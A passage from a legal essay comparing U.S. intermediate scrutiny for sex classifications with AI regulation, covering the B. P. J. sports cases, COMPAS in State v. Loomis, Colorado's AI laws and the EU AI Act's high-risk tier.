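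Those who think a rule must be right for each person have to explain the 1981 cases on statutory rape and draft registration, where the Court upheld laws that gave men no way to prove themselves exceptions. They answer that the Court defined each law's purpose so that no man could be an exception. For example, it took the purpose of the draft to be supplying combat troops, who were then all men.

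That explanation fits the results, but it lets a government easily avoid exceptions by how it defines its purpose. If a state says its purpose is to let girls compete only against biological females, no transgender girl can be an exception. Kavanaugh listed this among the states' aims. Sotomayor objected that it was circular, as Ginsburg had when Virginia defined its goal as single-sex education.

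### Does an exception demand a perfect fit?

The strongest reply to the scholars, from Concerned Women for America and Samaritan's Purse, concerns what "fit" can mean for one person. They start from *Craig*, where a 2% link between maleness and drunk-driving arrests was too weak. Intermediate scrutiny doesn't require a 100% link, so it has to tolerate some mistakes. But fit can't be measured as a percentage for a single plaintiff, because the state's reason either applies to her or doesn't. A court that looks only at her will rule against the state whenever the rule is wrong about her, which over many cases amounts to requiring a perfect fit.

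This argument is persuasive against the theory the appeals court accepted in the West Virginia case, which considered the law only as it applied to B. P. J. The two organizations point out that she could have won on that theory even if every other transgender girl dominated girls' sports. The argument is less persuasive against a claim about a subclass, because a court can ask whether a rule is right about most treated transgender girls without requiring it to be right about all of them.

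The organizations also object to claims about very small groups because they are concerned about predictability. A state cannot know in advance which unusual plaintiff will sue, so it may stop enforcing a law that is valid for nearly everyone. The scholars' approach reduces that risk because the state can set up the procedure and decide what people must prove. West Virginia had such a procedure for about five years. Challengers can still argue that a procedure is too hard to use, so some risk remains.

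### Who loses when the science is unsettled?

Kavanaugh said that the laws would stand even if some treated athletes had no advantage, because they would still fit males as a whole well enough. His second reason was that courts should give legislatures wide latitude when scientists disagree, as they do about the effects of treatment. He cited the International Olympic Committee, which said in March 2026 that there was no current evidence that suppressing testosterone eliminates the male advantage.

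The experts in B. P. J.'s case disagreed about the cause of that advantage. Her expert, an endocrinologist, said that testosterone in the bloodstream is the main known biological reason men outperform women on average. The state's expert, an exercise scientist, said that boys have some advantage even before puberty and that hormone treatment after male puberty does not eliminate the male advantage. His second point matters more for Hecox than for B. P. J., who never went through male puberty. For B. P. J., much depended on whether boys' early advantage is real and lasting, and no judge had made a finding on that question.

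Sotomayor accepted that legislatures deserve some deference on science but objected to making that deference conclusive. Kavanaugh had relied mainly on cases decided under rational-basis review, where a state doesn't have to prove anything. The Olympic committee policy he cited was published two months after the justices heard argument, so it was not part of the evidence in either case. Two American sports bodies he also cited had changed their rules after a presidential order threatened the funding of schools that let transgender girls play on girls' teams.

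Idaho's legislature had also stated as a finding that puberty blockers and hormones do not reduce the benefit of natural testosterone. The study it cited had not examined transgender athletes, and the researchers removed the relevant conclusions after peer review. A court that defers to a legislature's finding may therefore be relying on a claim nobody has checked, although this does not prove that the athletes were right.

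Uncertainty helped the states in *B. P. J.*, although it had counted against the state in the Virginia Military Institute case. If later courts follow *B. P. J.* on this point, intermediate scrutiny will move closer to rational-basis review wherever experts disagree. They don't have to follow it, since Kavanaugh said the scientific question would not have changed the result.

### A tool that is right 92% of the time

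The same disagreement arises for any system that scores people. Suppose an agency uses software to decide who qualifies for a benefit. The software is right for only 60% of applicants whose records come from abroad, compared with 93% of other applicants. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases if that subgroup is small and if it is large.

| | Subgroup is 3% of cases | Subgroup is 30% of cases |
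|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 92% | 83% |
| People in the subgroup | 300 | 3,000 |
| Wrong decisions in the subgroup | 120 | 1,200 |
| Wrong decisions about everyone else | 679 | 490 |

An applicant with foreign records has a 40% chance of a wrong decision in both columns, compared with 7% for anyone else. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging that applicant's risk. The agency could raise it from 83% to 92% just by using the same software in a region with fewer such applicants.

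The opinions in *B. P. J.* do not govern software like this, which may not use sex at all, but they suggest different tests for it. On the majority's approach, the software would probably pass if the subgroup were 3% of cases, and the agency would owe those 300 people no special treatment. At 30%, the subgroup might be "especially large", which would put the whole system in doubt, not just its use on people with foreign records. The agency could not tell from Kavanaugh's opinion where between 3% and 30% the result changes.

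Sotomayor's approach would apply at either size, because the agency can easily identify the subgroup. The agency would have to explain why it doesn't handle these applicants some other way, such as by giving their files to a caseworker (300 files in the first column and 3,000 in the second). A small subgroup is cheaper to exempt, so its size would weaken the agency's justification under her approach, even though the same fact would be enough to uphold the software under the majority's.

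The scholars would probably let the agency use the software on everyone if applicants could easily correct a mistake, for instance by sending in a missing document. This could also help the 679 people outside the subgroup who received wrong decisions. But it would help only applicants who knew the decision was wrong and could prove it.

The perfect-fit objection is strong if each person can challenge the software individually. In the first column, all 799 people with wrong decisions would have a claim, and no real system could meet that standard. A rule about subgroups requires much less. If the agency raised the software's accuracy for the subgroup to 93%, the software would still be wrong about 21 of the 300.

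A rule about subgroups has a different weakness, because a tester can keep inventing new subgroups. Suppose the software is right 93% of the time for everybody, and a tester checks 100 separate subgroups of 20 people each. About five of them will show an accuracy of 80% or lower by chance. A regulator would have to name in advance the subgroups that count, or require enough cases in each to rule out chance.

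Uncertainty is also a weaker excuse here than it was in *B. P. J.* West Virginia could not easily have settled how puberty blockers affect athletes. An agency that knows the right answers in past cases can check the software's decisions against those answers for each subgroup before using it on anyone.

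## What does the standard say when an algorithm itself uses sex?

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the best-known American case about an algorithm that uses sex, the court did not decide whether intermediate scrutiny allows such use. Wisconsin judges were consulting COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge refused him probation, partly because the risk assessment suggested he was at "extremely high risk to re-offend".

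Loomis argued that COMPAS used his sex and that a court may not sentence anyone on that basis. Both sides agreed that men, on average, reoffend more than women. Loomis cited *Craig* to show that a generalization can be accurate and still unconstitutional. But he relied only on the right to due process, which concerns fair procedure, so the Wisconsin Supreme Court never applied intermediate scrutiny. The court held that using sex "promotes accuracy" and that a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women (opinion reprinted in California Courts, 2024). It also held that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his sex. The judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

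The court did bar judges from using a COMPAS score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. It also required each report to carry written warnings, for example that the scores rest on group data and that some studies suggest the tool rates minority offenders too high. None of the warnings mentions sex. In 2017 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

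### Two ways to use sex

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, kept its method secret, so the parties could not agree on how the program used sex. Loomis believed being male raised his score. The state said COMPAS scored men and women the same way and then compared each offender with others of the same sex, a step called norming. The law professor Deborah Hellman accepts the state's account in *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, but the Wisconsin court did not decide which account was correct.

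If sex is an input, a man gets a higher risk score than a woman with the same record, but norming by sex usually lowers his score relative to hers. Suppose a man and a woman both have a raw score of 20, which is higher than half of men's scores and 80% of women's. Norming puts the man in the middle of the scale and the woman near the top. If the state was right that COMPAS used sex for norming, it probably made Loomis look less dangerous than a comparison with all offenders would have.

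The court's point about accuracy also fits adding sex as an input better than it fits norming. Adding sex can improve an estimate of someone's chance of reoffending. Norming ranks a woman's risk against that of other women, and a judge who mistakes a high rank for a high probability will overestimate the danger she poses.

### Would it survive intermediate scrutiny?

A state might argue that a tool doesn't classify by sex when sex is only one of dozens of inputs. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, doubt that courts would accept this argument. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan admissions system that gave minority applicants 20 points out of 150, although the system also counted grades, test scores and many other factors. The same reasoning should apply to sex, so courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to the tool.

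The state would then have a strong argument about fit. Criminologists have long known that women commit violent crimes at a much lower rate than men. Oklahoma's beer law restricted every young man because of his sex alone, whereas a risk tool combines sex with criminal history and other facts. The state could distinguish *Orr*, where a hearing could show which spouse needed support, because no hearing can show what a defendant will do in five years. It could also cite *B. P. J.*, where the majority judged fit across the whole group rather than for each person.

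The challenger would answer that a man who will never reoffend still gets a worse score because of what other men have done. Virginia lost even though the Court assumed it was right about most women. Ho and Xiang also cite two pension cases. In one, a plan charged women more because they lived about five years longer on average, and the Court wrote that "even a true generalization about the class" was not a sufficient reason. Ho and Xiang describe that ruling as a constitutional decision, but the Court decided both cases under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, so they support the challenger only by analogy.

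The state's purpose matters too. Sex may help predict crime, but it has no bearing on how much punishment someone deserves for a crime already committed. Including sex in the score would fit the state's purpose more closely if the state relied on the score only to choose the conditions of supervision, rather than to lengthen a prison term. The limits that the Wisconsin court set for due process reasons would therefore also help the state under intermediate scrutiny.

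According to Hellman, some scholars think any government use of sex in such a tool violates equal protection, while others would allow it if sex is highly predictive. Existing cases support both views. The challenger probably has the better argument when sex alone keeps a man in prison, because *Virginia* is close to that situation and the majority in *B. P. J.* relied partly on features of sport. This is a prediction about how judges would rule, since the words "substantially related" don't settle the question.

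The standard is clearer about proof. Loomis lost partly because he had to show that his sex affected the sentence. Under intermediate scrutiny, he would have had to show only that COMPAS classified by sex, and both sides accepted that it did in some way. The state would then have had to justify the practice, and Northpointe's secrecy would have hurt the state instead of Loomis. Wisconsin had not tested COMPAS on its own population. A government that expects such review has good reason to find out how a tool works before buying it. Loomis might still have lost, because the judge said the score made no difference.

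### Hellman's proposal

Hellman thinks courts should ask why sex predicts something, rather than how accurately it does. If past injustice against one sex is a plausible cause, she would have them ask whether using sex would make that injustice worse. If it would, they should presume the use invalid, though the government could still try to justify it.

Hellman supports this with an example about life insurance. A woman whose partner has beaten her is more likely to die in the coming year, so an insurer that cares only about accuracy will charge her more. The insurer did not cause the abuse, but it makes her pay for having suffered it. She argues that this counts against the higher price, although it may not be decisive, because other customers have to cover the cost if the woman doesn't.

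The principle fits the case of dependent spouses. Sex predicted dependency in *Frontiero* largely because employers and social expectations had kept women out of work. The Air Force rule used that result of discrimination as a reason to demand extra proof from women. How accurately sex predicted dependency can't explain what was wrong with the rule. Hellman draws on the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon's observation that a more sexist society would make sex a better predictor without making its use any fairer.

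Hellman's principle leads to a different result for fitness standards. In 2016 a federal appeals court accepted the FBI's separate physical requirements for men and women. Hellman doubts that injustice explains most of the difference in strength, and even if it did, separate standards tend to open jobs to women. This reasoning explains why the Virginia Military Institute could adjust its training for women but not exclude them. But a man who fails the men's test and would have passed the women's loses a job because of his sex, and Hellman's principle creates no presumption in his favor. She says a sex classification can also be wrong for other reasons, such as being demeaning.

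Hellman's answer on recidivism is uncertain. Researchers disagree about whether testosterone causes violence, and although boys and girls grow up under different expectations, she isn't sure that all of those differences are unjust. She therefore looks at the effect of using sex. Using it as an input generally helps women, who have suffered most of the injustice, so she would presume that use valid. Norming, the practice Wisconsin defended, hurts women and might be invalid. On her account, norming is the more suspect of the two, but a woman would have been better placed than Loomis to challenge it.

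Hellman's approach separates uses of sex that the usual test treats alike, but it requires judges to decide why men commit more crime, which researchers have not settled. Results would depend heavily on how much evidence is enough to make a cause "plausible". The principle also gives no clear answer in *Craig*, because it is as hard to say whether injustice explains young men's drunk driving as whether it explains violent crime. Hellman suggests that some men who win these cases have suffered injustice themselves, such as men kept out of nursing by social pressure, but that does not describe the young men in *Craig*, who wanted to buy beer.

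### When ignoring sex makes a tool worse for women

Removing sex from a tool can also cause harm. Hellman cites a study by Jennifer Skeem and colleagues, who found that one sex-neutral tool overestimates women's risk unless its users consider women's reoffending rates separately. To see how this happens, suppose 1,000 prisoners have the same score on a tool that ignores sex.

| | Men | Women | Everyone |
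|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners with this score | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Number who would reoffend | 400 | 60 | 460 |
| Actual rate | 50% | 30% | 46% |

The tool estimates everyone's risk at 46%. That is four points too low for the men and 16 points too high for the women, because most of the people in the data are men.

Correcting the tool's estimates by adding sex can free women or keep men in prison, depending on the parole board's cutoff. If the board refuses parole to anyone with a predicted risk of reoffending above 40%, the sex-neutral tool keeps everyone in prison, including 140 women who would not have reoffended. Adding sex would release all the women, 60 of whom would reoffend, while the men would stay in prison. If the cutoff is 48%, the sex-neutral tool releases everyone, but adding sex keeps all 800 men in prison, half of whom would not have reoffended.

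A risk-assessment tool that ignores sex normally gets rational-basis review, even if it overestimates women's risk. Adding sex to fix the error triggers intermediate scrutiny, so equal protection law makes the less accurate tool easier to defend. Ho and Xiang worry that this kind of legal risk will lead governments to the worst response, "turning a blind eye" to bias.

The paper's example is a hiring tool that counts elective courses in computer science. Minority students take fewer of these courses, partly because they feel alienated in the classes, and the number they take predicts almost nothing about how well they later perform. A tool that ignores group membership therefore rejects many strong minority candidates. If the tool uses group membership, it can give the courses less weight for minority candidates, which makes it fairer and more accurate.

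Such a correction faces strict scrutiny if it uses race. Ho and Xiang think it is most likely to survive under the government contracting cases, where the Court has allowed explicit racial remedies if the government has strong evidence of discrimination for which it is responsible. The correction would have to be in proportion to that government's share of the responsibility. They wrote before the Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions, which may have made such a correction harder to defend.

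Correcting for sex should be easier than correcting for race. *Hogan* allows a classification that intentionally and directly helps the sex that is at a disadvantage, and a state could point to test results showing that its tool overestimates women's risk. Oddly, even if a state proved that a tool made equally large errors about women and about black defendants, it could more easily use sex to correct the errors about women than use race to correct the errors about black defendants. The Wisconsin court cited an analysis by the news organization ProPublica, which found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants, though Northpointe disputed the analysis.

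Testing a tool for differences between men and women is probably legally safer than adjusting its scores by sex. Recording people's sex does not by itself trigger review, so an agency should be able to compare error rates for men and women. It could then look for a sex-neutral fix, such as a better measure of criminal history, before changing anyone's score because of sex.

Article 4a, a new provision of the European Union's AI Act, permits the use of sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, religion and health, to detect and correct bias. EU data protection law otherwise restricts the use of such data. The AI Act already gave providers of high-risk systems a similar permission if other data would not be enough and they deleted the sensitive data afterwards. Sex is not on the EU's list of specially protected data, so a company that only wants to compare results for men and women does not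 need Article 4a. The article also doesn't settle whether a company may then treat people differently to correct the bias, which is a matter for equality law.

### Private companies and state AI laws

The Equal Protection Clause binds only government. It covers a Wisconsin court that uses COMPAS, even though a private company wrote the program, but not a private bank or employer that uses a similar tool. Statutes govern those banks and employers, and some are stricter than intermediate scrutiny. The Civil Rights Act of 1991, for example, forbids employers from adjusting scores on employment tests by race or sex, which rules out the kind of norming Wisconsin described.

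A government can also avoid intermediate scrutiny by leaving sex out and using inputs that differ between men and women, as Massachusetts did with its preference for veterans in *Feeney*. Machine learning makes such inputs easier to find, and a challenger would still have to prove intent to discriminate. Hellman accepts that *Feeney* conflicts with her principle and thinks the conflict is a reason to change the doctrine.

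Colorado tried to cover both private companies and unequal effects with a 2024 law, SB 24-205. The law required those who develop or use high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in areas such as lending, hiring and student admissions. It exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

That law now faces an equal protection challenge. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general on April 9, 2026, and the federal government joined on xAI's side two weeks later. The Justice Department (2026) objects to the exemption and to the duty to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex. It argues that companies could meet that duty only by adjusting their systems for each group, so that "demographic calibration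 becomes the standard for compliance".

One weakness in the objection to the duty is that Colorado's law did not itself sort anyone by sex or race, and under *Feeney* a neutral law doesn't get closer review just because of its effects. The federal government would have to show that the law pushed companies into sorting people, but a company might instead comply by dropping an unreliable input. The exemption is easier to challenge because it allowed companies to treat people differently by race or sex for approved reasons. A court might apply strict scrutiny to the exemption where it covers race and intermediate scrutiny where it covers sex, and so uphold only part of it.

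By mid-November the court had not ruled on the equal protection claim. On April 27 it suspended enforcement of the Colorado law with all sides' agreement, and the order also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports that Colorado repealed the law on May 14 and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the state scheduled a hearing on the new law's rules for October 26. xAI has 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction and, if necessary, rewrite its complaint for the new law.

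## Where does AI law already have a middle tier, and what does it demand?

The European Union's AI Act has a middle tier, but scholars count the Act's tiers differently. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, compare the Act to a traffic light, with a short list of banned practices as red, a longer list of high-risk systems as yellow, and everything else as green. On this count, high-risk systems are the middle tier. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, count four tiers, because some systems with no other duties, such as customer-service chatbots, still have to disclose that they are AI. These transparency duties form a second middle tier, between high and minimal risk.

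The three-tier count works better for a comparison with the courts because transparency duties depend on what a system does, not on how dangerous it is, and can apply on top of the high-risk duties. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and also has to disclose that it is a chatbot. The high-risk tier is closer to intermediate scrutiny because it requires someone to show that a system is good enough, while transparency duties only require a company to state a fact.

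A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or an elevator, or because the Act lists its use. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules outside the three tiers.

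### What the high-risk tier demands

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The EU agreed in May 2026 to delay these duties, so providers do not have to meet them yet. Once they apply, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to do the following:

- It must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that it can reasonably foresee, including risks from predictable misuse. It then has to reduce them, test the software, and take account of new evidence after sale.
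- It must train and test the software on data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. The data must also suit the people the software will rank.
- It must write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years.
- It must give customers instructions that state the software's purpose, accuracy and limits, and how well it performs for particular groups of people.
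- It must design the software so that a person can oversee it.
- It must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- It must run a quality-management system with thirteen required elements and monitor the software after sale.

Much of this is paperwork, but some of it could change the product. A provider that had trained its software mostly on men's applications might have to collect more applications from women before selling it. Kaminski and Selbst use COMPAS as an example of the problem, since Wisconsin had not tested it on the state's own population.

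The duty to report results for particular groups helps reveal errors that averages hide. If software for awarding benefits is much less accurate for applicants with foreign records, an agency that buys it should learn this from the instructions. But the Act does not say how large a gap in accuracy is too large.

The Act puts lighter duties on deployers, the organizations that use a high-risk system in their work. An employer that buys hiring software has to follow the provider's instructions, make sure the data it enters are relevant, and usually keep the logs for at least six months. It has to tell applicants that it used the software to make a decision about them. After a serious incident, it must stop using the software and alert the provider and the authorities. In some contexts, a deployer must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

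Responsibility can get lost between the provider and the deployer, for example in human oversight. The provider decides how much oversight a system needs and writes this into the instructions. The deployer has to assign the job to someone with the necessary training and authority. Otherwise, according to two scholars quoted by Kaminski and Selbst, users "must simply follow the instruction manual". If the instructions require only that a recruiter look at the ranking, an employer may comply even if its recruiter always picks the top name.

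### Who checks

Before sale, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment. This covers its quality-management system, its technical documentation and its plan for monitoring the system after sale. Who carries out the assessment depends on the kind of system:

- Providers of most listed systems, including those for hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, may assess themselves.
- Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves if they follow published standards. Otherwise they need an outside assessor, usually a private organization that a national authority has approved.
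- Providers of AI in products such as medical devices follow the existing safety law for that product, which requires an outside assessor.

Elevator control software therefore gets an outside check, while software that decides who gets a job interview does not. European scholars and activists have objected that this arrangement does not take fundamental rights seriously enough, and the EU's data protection authorities unsuccessfully asked for outside checks. Kaminski and Selbst find it even more surprising that providers of AI for critical infrastructure may check their own systems.

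The case for self-assessment is that a manufacturer knows its own product best. EU law has relied on this idea for many ordinary goods, but not for medicines, which a public agency assesses before sale. The argument is stronger for toys than for hiring software, because a toy maker can test whether a part breaks off, while a software company may know its own code well but know little about how employers will use its rankings.

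Private organizations also write much of the detail. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, to draft technical standards for the high-risk duties. Their joint committee had not finished when Kaminski and Selbst wrote. A provider that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. A technical committee, rather than lawmakers or judges, may therefore decide how representative "sufficiently representative" data must be. Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law on the outside and softer standards within. Authorities can still reject the presumption if a standard has shortcomings, and the Commission can write its own specifications if the standards are late or inadequate.

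Public authorities do most of their work after a system is sold. They can inspect a provider's documentation and training data, order it to fix or withdraw a system, and recall the system if it refuses. A provider that neglects its high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of annual revenue, whichever is higher. The maximum for a banned practice is €35 million or 7%. Kaminski and Selbst consider this a relatively light approach that depends heavily on providers' good faith.

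### The high-risk tier beside intermediate scrutiny

| | Intermediate scrutiny | High-risk tier of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must justify | The government, once a challenger shows that a law classifies by sex | The provider, before sale, even if nobody has complained |
| What purpose counts | An important one that was the government's real reason | Any purpose the provider states, unless the Act or another law forbids it |
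| How close the fit must be | The classification must be substantially related to the purpose | The system must perform consistently for its stated purpose, with "appropriate" accuracy and an acceptable remaining risk |
| Who reviews | A judge, after someone sues | Usually the provider itself, sometimes an outside assessor, and public authorities after sale |
| What an affected person can do | Ask a court to strike the law down | Complain to an authority and request an explanation of some decisions, but not sue under the Act |

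Intermediate scrutiny and the EU AI Act both place the burden on the party with better access to the facts. In the Virginia Military Institute case, Virginia lost because it did not meet that burden. A court made that decision, but under the AI Act, a provider that assesses itself decides whether it has met its own burden.

The two systems differ most in how they treat purpose. Under intermediate scrutiny, a court can strike down an accurate rule because its purpose is not important enough, as when the Air Force defended its rule on dependent husbands only as a convenience. The AI Act does not require a listed use to be worthwhile. A company may sell software that predicts which applicants will stay longest in a job, even if length of stay matters little to the employer.

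A provider's stated purpose still matters, because it sets the target for testing. This creates a problem like the one in Virginia's case, where the state wrote the exclusion of women into its goal. Suppose a provider says its software finds applicants who resemble a firm's current staff. At a firm that employs mostly men, the software could do this very accurately and reject most women. It would pass a test of whether it serves its stated purpose, although the provider would still have to address discrimination as a risk to fundamental rights.

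The Act also gives individuals less recourse than a court does. Sally Reed could ask judges to strike down the preference for men, but an applicant rejected by hiring software would have to sue under another law, such as an anti-discrimination law. However, an authority can recall a faulty system for everyone, including applicants who never learned that it had made a mistake about them.

### How much remaining risk is acceptable?

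The AI Act requires the risk that remains after precautions to be "judged to be acceptable", but it gives no measure of acceptability and does not say who judges. In most cases the provider will. Levy and Perl found the same gap in China's rules and in the voluntary framework that many American companies follow. The intermediate standard's terms, "important" and "substantially related", are also vague, but unlike the high-risk tier's, they have been applied by courts in public for fifty years. In *Craig*, for example, an arrest rate of 2% was not enough to justify the sex classification.

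*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) examines how far the drafts required providers to reduce risk. The Commission's 2021 draft required them to reduce risks "as far as possible". This wording closely followed the EU's medical device rules but left out their explanation that a manufacturer need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance between the device's benefits and its risks. Since a provider can always add another precaution, the draft set no point at which providers could stop.

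Such a rule had already caused problems in medical device regulation. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers weigh the cost of reducing a risk, and a later European version excluded economic considerations. The organizations that certify devices then reported uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk". Some consultants told manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Companies still considered cost, but the strict wording encouraged them to hide it.

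Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's draft, which required a risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". They explain reasonableness through the law of negligence, which considers how likely and severe a harm would be, what a precaution costs, and how much the precaution would make the activity less useful. Their example is a speed limit of 5 km per hour, which would reduce deaths but make cars nearly useless.

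Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 300 qualified applicants a year. Having a person review borderline cases would cost €60,000 and prevent 200 of those rejections, at €300 each. Redesigning the software would cost another €400,000 and prevent 20 more, at €20,000 each. A reasonable provider would pay for the review but probably not for the redesign, while a provider that had to reduce the risk as far as possible would pay for both. Reasonableness helps a provider choose between precautions, but it is less helpful for deciding whether the 100 wrongful rejections left after the review are acceptable.

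The enacted Act is a compromise. It requires providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", a phrase from the Parliament's draft, but does not explicitly require the final judgment to be reasonable. It therefore leaves open how much weight a provider may give to cost.

Reasonableness also shares a weakness with Justice Marshall's sliding scale. Both list factors without saying how to weigh them. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that weighing them requires political and moral judgment. Even judges, who have constitutional authority to weigh competing interests, find this difficult, and a company has a financial interest in deciding that a cheap precaution is enough. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that regulators should give detailed guidance and that the people a system affects should have a say. That seems right, because "reasonable" alone would still leave the provider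 to judge itself.

### Replacing "acceptable" with a number

Levy and Perl want a public authority to decide how often a system may fail and under what conditions it must work. Testers would estimate an upper limit on the system's failure rate from samples, without needing to see how it works inside. The system would pass if that limit was below the permitted rate. Their model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour.

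Testers start with an input that the system classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a road sign. They make many small random changes to it and record the system's confidence in its best wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a bell curve, sometimes after a mathematical adjustment, the testers can estimate how often a random change would cause an error. They repeat the process for a random sample of photographs in the same category and average the results. On small networks for preventing aircraft collisions, where researchers could also calculate the error rate exactly, the estimates were off by less than 1%.

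The average becomes more precise as testers sample more inputs. Levy and Perl rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from the true value. To be 95% confident that the average is within a margin *t* of the true rate, testers need about 1.84/*t*² inputs. A margin of one percentage point requires about 18,400 inputs, and a margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many. A margin of one in a billion would require nearly two billion billion inputs. The method can therefore support limits of a few percent, but it cannot establish aviation's limit.

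A more important limitation for the high-risk tier is that the test measures whether small random changes make a system fail, not whether the system treats people fairly. Hiring software that consistently gave women lower scores could be very stable. The method also does not cover deliberate attacks, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that its scores do not always follow a bell curve. Kaminski and Selbst make a similar argument about risk regulation in general: measuring and predicting harm can work for physical safety but suits human rights poorly.

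The proposal's better idea is to let engineers measure how often a system fails but have a public authority decide how much failure people have to accept. This would take that decision away from providers even if no single number could cover every kind of harm.

### Fixed categories and vague duties

The legal scholar Martin Ebers, whom Levy and Perl cite, argues that the Act's risk categories are predefined and inflexible. Systems enter the tier based on a list of areas of use, and nobody first measures how dangerous each one is. A simple tool that finds duplicate records can fall within a listed area, and its provider must then show that an exception applies. Healthcare software that is not legally a medical device can stay outside the tier even if it could harm patients.

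The AI Act's tiers therefore follow the stakes less closely than its language of risk suggests. The list is partly based on kind, like the trigger for intermediate scrutiny, and is similarly easy to apply. Both the Act and the court standard combine a fairly clear trigger with vague duties, so Ebers's criticism of the categories could apply to both.

### Vietnam, South Korea and Colorado

The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides AI systems into high, medium and low risk. VietnamPlus reports that it took effect on March 1, 2026. According to VietNamNet, a November 2025 draft had a fourth level for unacceptable risk. The enacted law instead lists prohibited acts in a separate article.

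Vietnam's AI law classifies a system as medium-risk if it could confuse, influence or manipulate people who do not realize that they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. A system is high-risk if it could cause significant damage, for example to people's lives, health or rights. The medium tier therefore covers deception rather than moderate harm in general, and software that could cause modest harm without deceiving anybody would be low-risk.

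A provider of a medium-risk system must classify it, keep a file supporting the classification and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before putting it into service. The provider must also tell users they are dealing with AI, and must explain the system's purpose, general operation and safeguards if an authority asks during an inspection. Authorities supervise these systems through reports, sample tests or independent assessments. These duties resemble the EU's transparency rules but come with more supervision.

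Vietnam's high-risk tier is the closer match for the EU's. It requires risk management, good data, documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment. An outside body must carry out the assessment for systems on a list set by the prime minister. Unlike the EU Act, Vietnam's law also requires an organization using a high-risk system to compensate victims for damage the system causes, even if the organization followed all the rules, with exceptions for cases such as emergencies.

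South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Levy and Perl include it in the international move toward regulating AI by risk. They found that no major framework that is part of this move defines acceptable risk in measurable terms.

Colorado has moved away from a high-risk tier. Its 2024 law regulated "high-risk" systems but was never implemented (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). The replacement covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirement to assess a system's impact (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Goodwin attributes the change to growing concern about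 overregulation.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions in seven areas: education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. A tool is either covered or not, so the law has no middle tier in the strict sense. Developers must describe a covered tool's uses, training data and known limits to the organizations that use it. Those organizations must notify people that the tool is in use. If a decision is unfavorable, they must explain it and the tool's part in it within thirty days.

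A person who gets an unfavorable result may also correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a human review, although only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must consider the available evidence and may not default to the tool's output. This protects the individual more than the EU's oversight duties do, since a recruiter who always picked the tool's top-ranked candidate would not meet this requirement. It also resembles the chance to prove an exception that the Equal Protection Scholars want under intermediate scrutiny. But the right to correct data does not cover predictions or scores. An applicant could correct a false record of a missed loan payment, but not a low credit score that correctly reflected the tool's formula.

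Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, and the people it protects cannot sue under it. The detailed rules were still in draft in late October, two months before the law takes effect. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that the attorney general plans to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber, a business lobby, wants at least twelve months' delay and objects that the state has neither defined those words nor bound itself to them. Consumers also cannot tell from those words which violations the state will act on.

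## Who decides whether an AI system is in the middle tier?

In the European Union, the company that provides an AI system usually decides whether the system is high-risk. No authority has to agree before the system goes on sale, although one can overrule the company later. A company that classifies its system outside the high-risk tier avoids the testing, documentation and oversight that the tier requires.

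### Two routes into the high-risk tier

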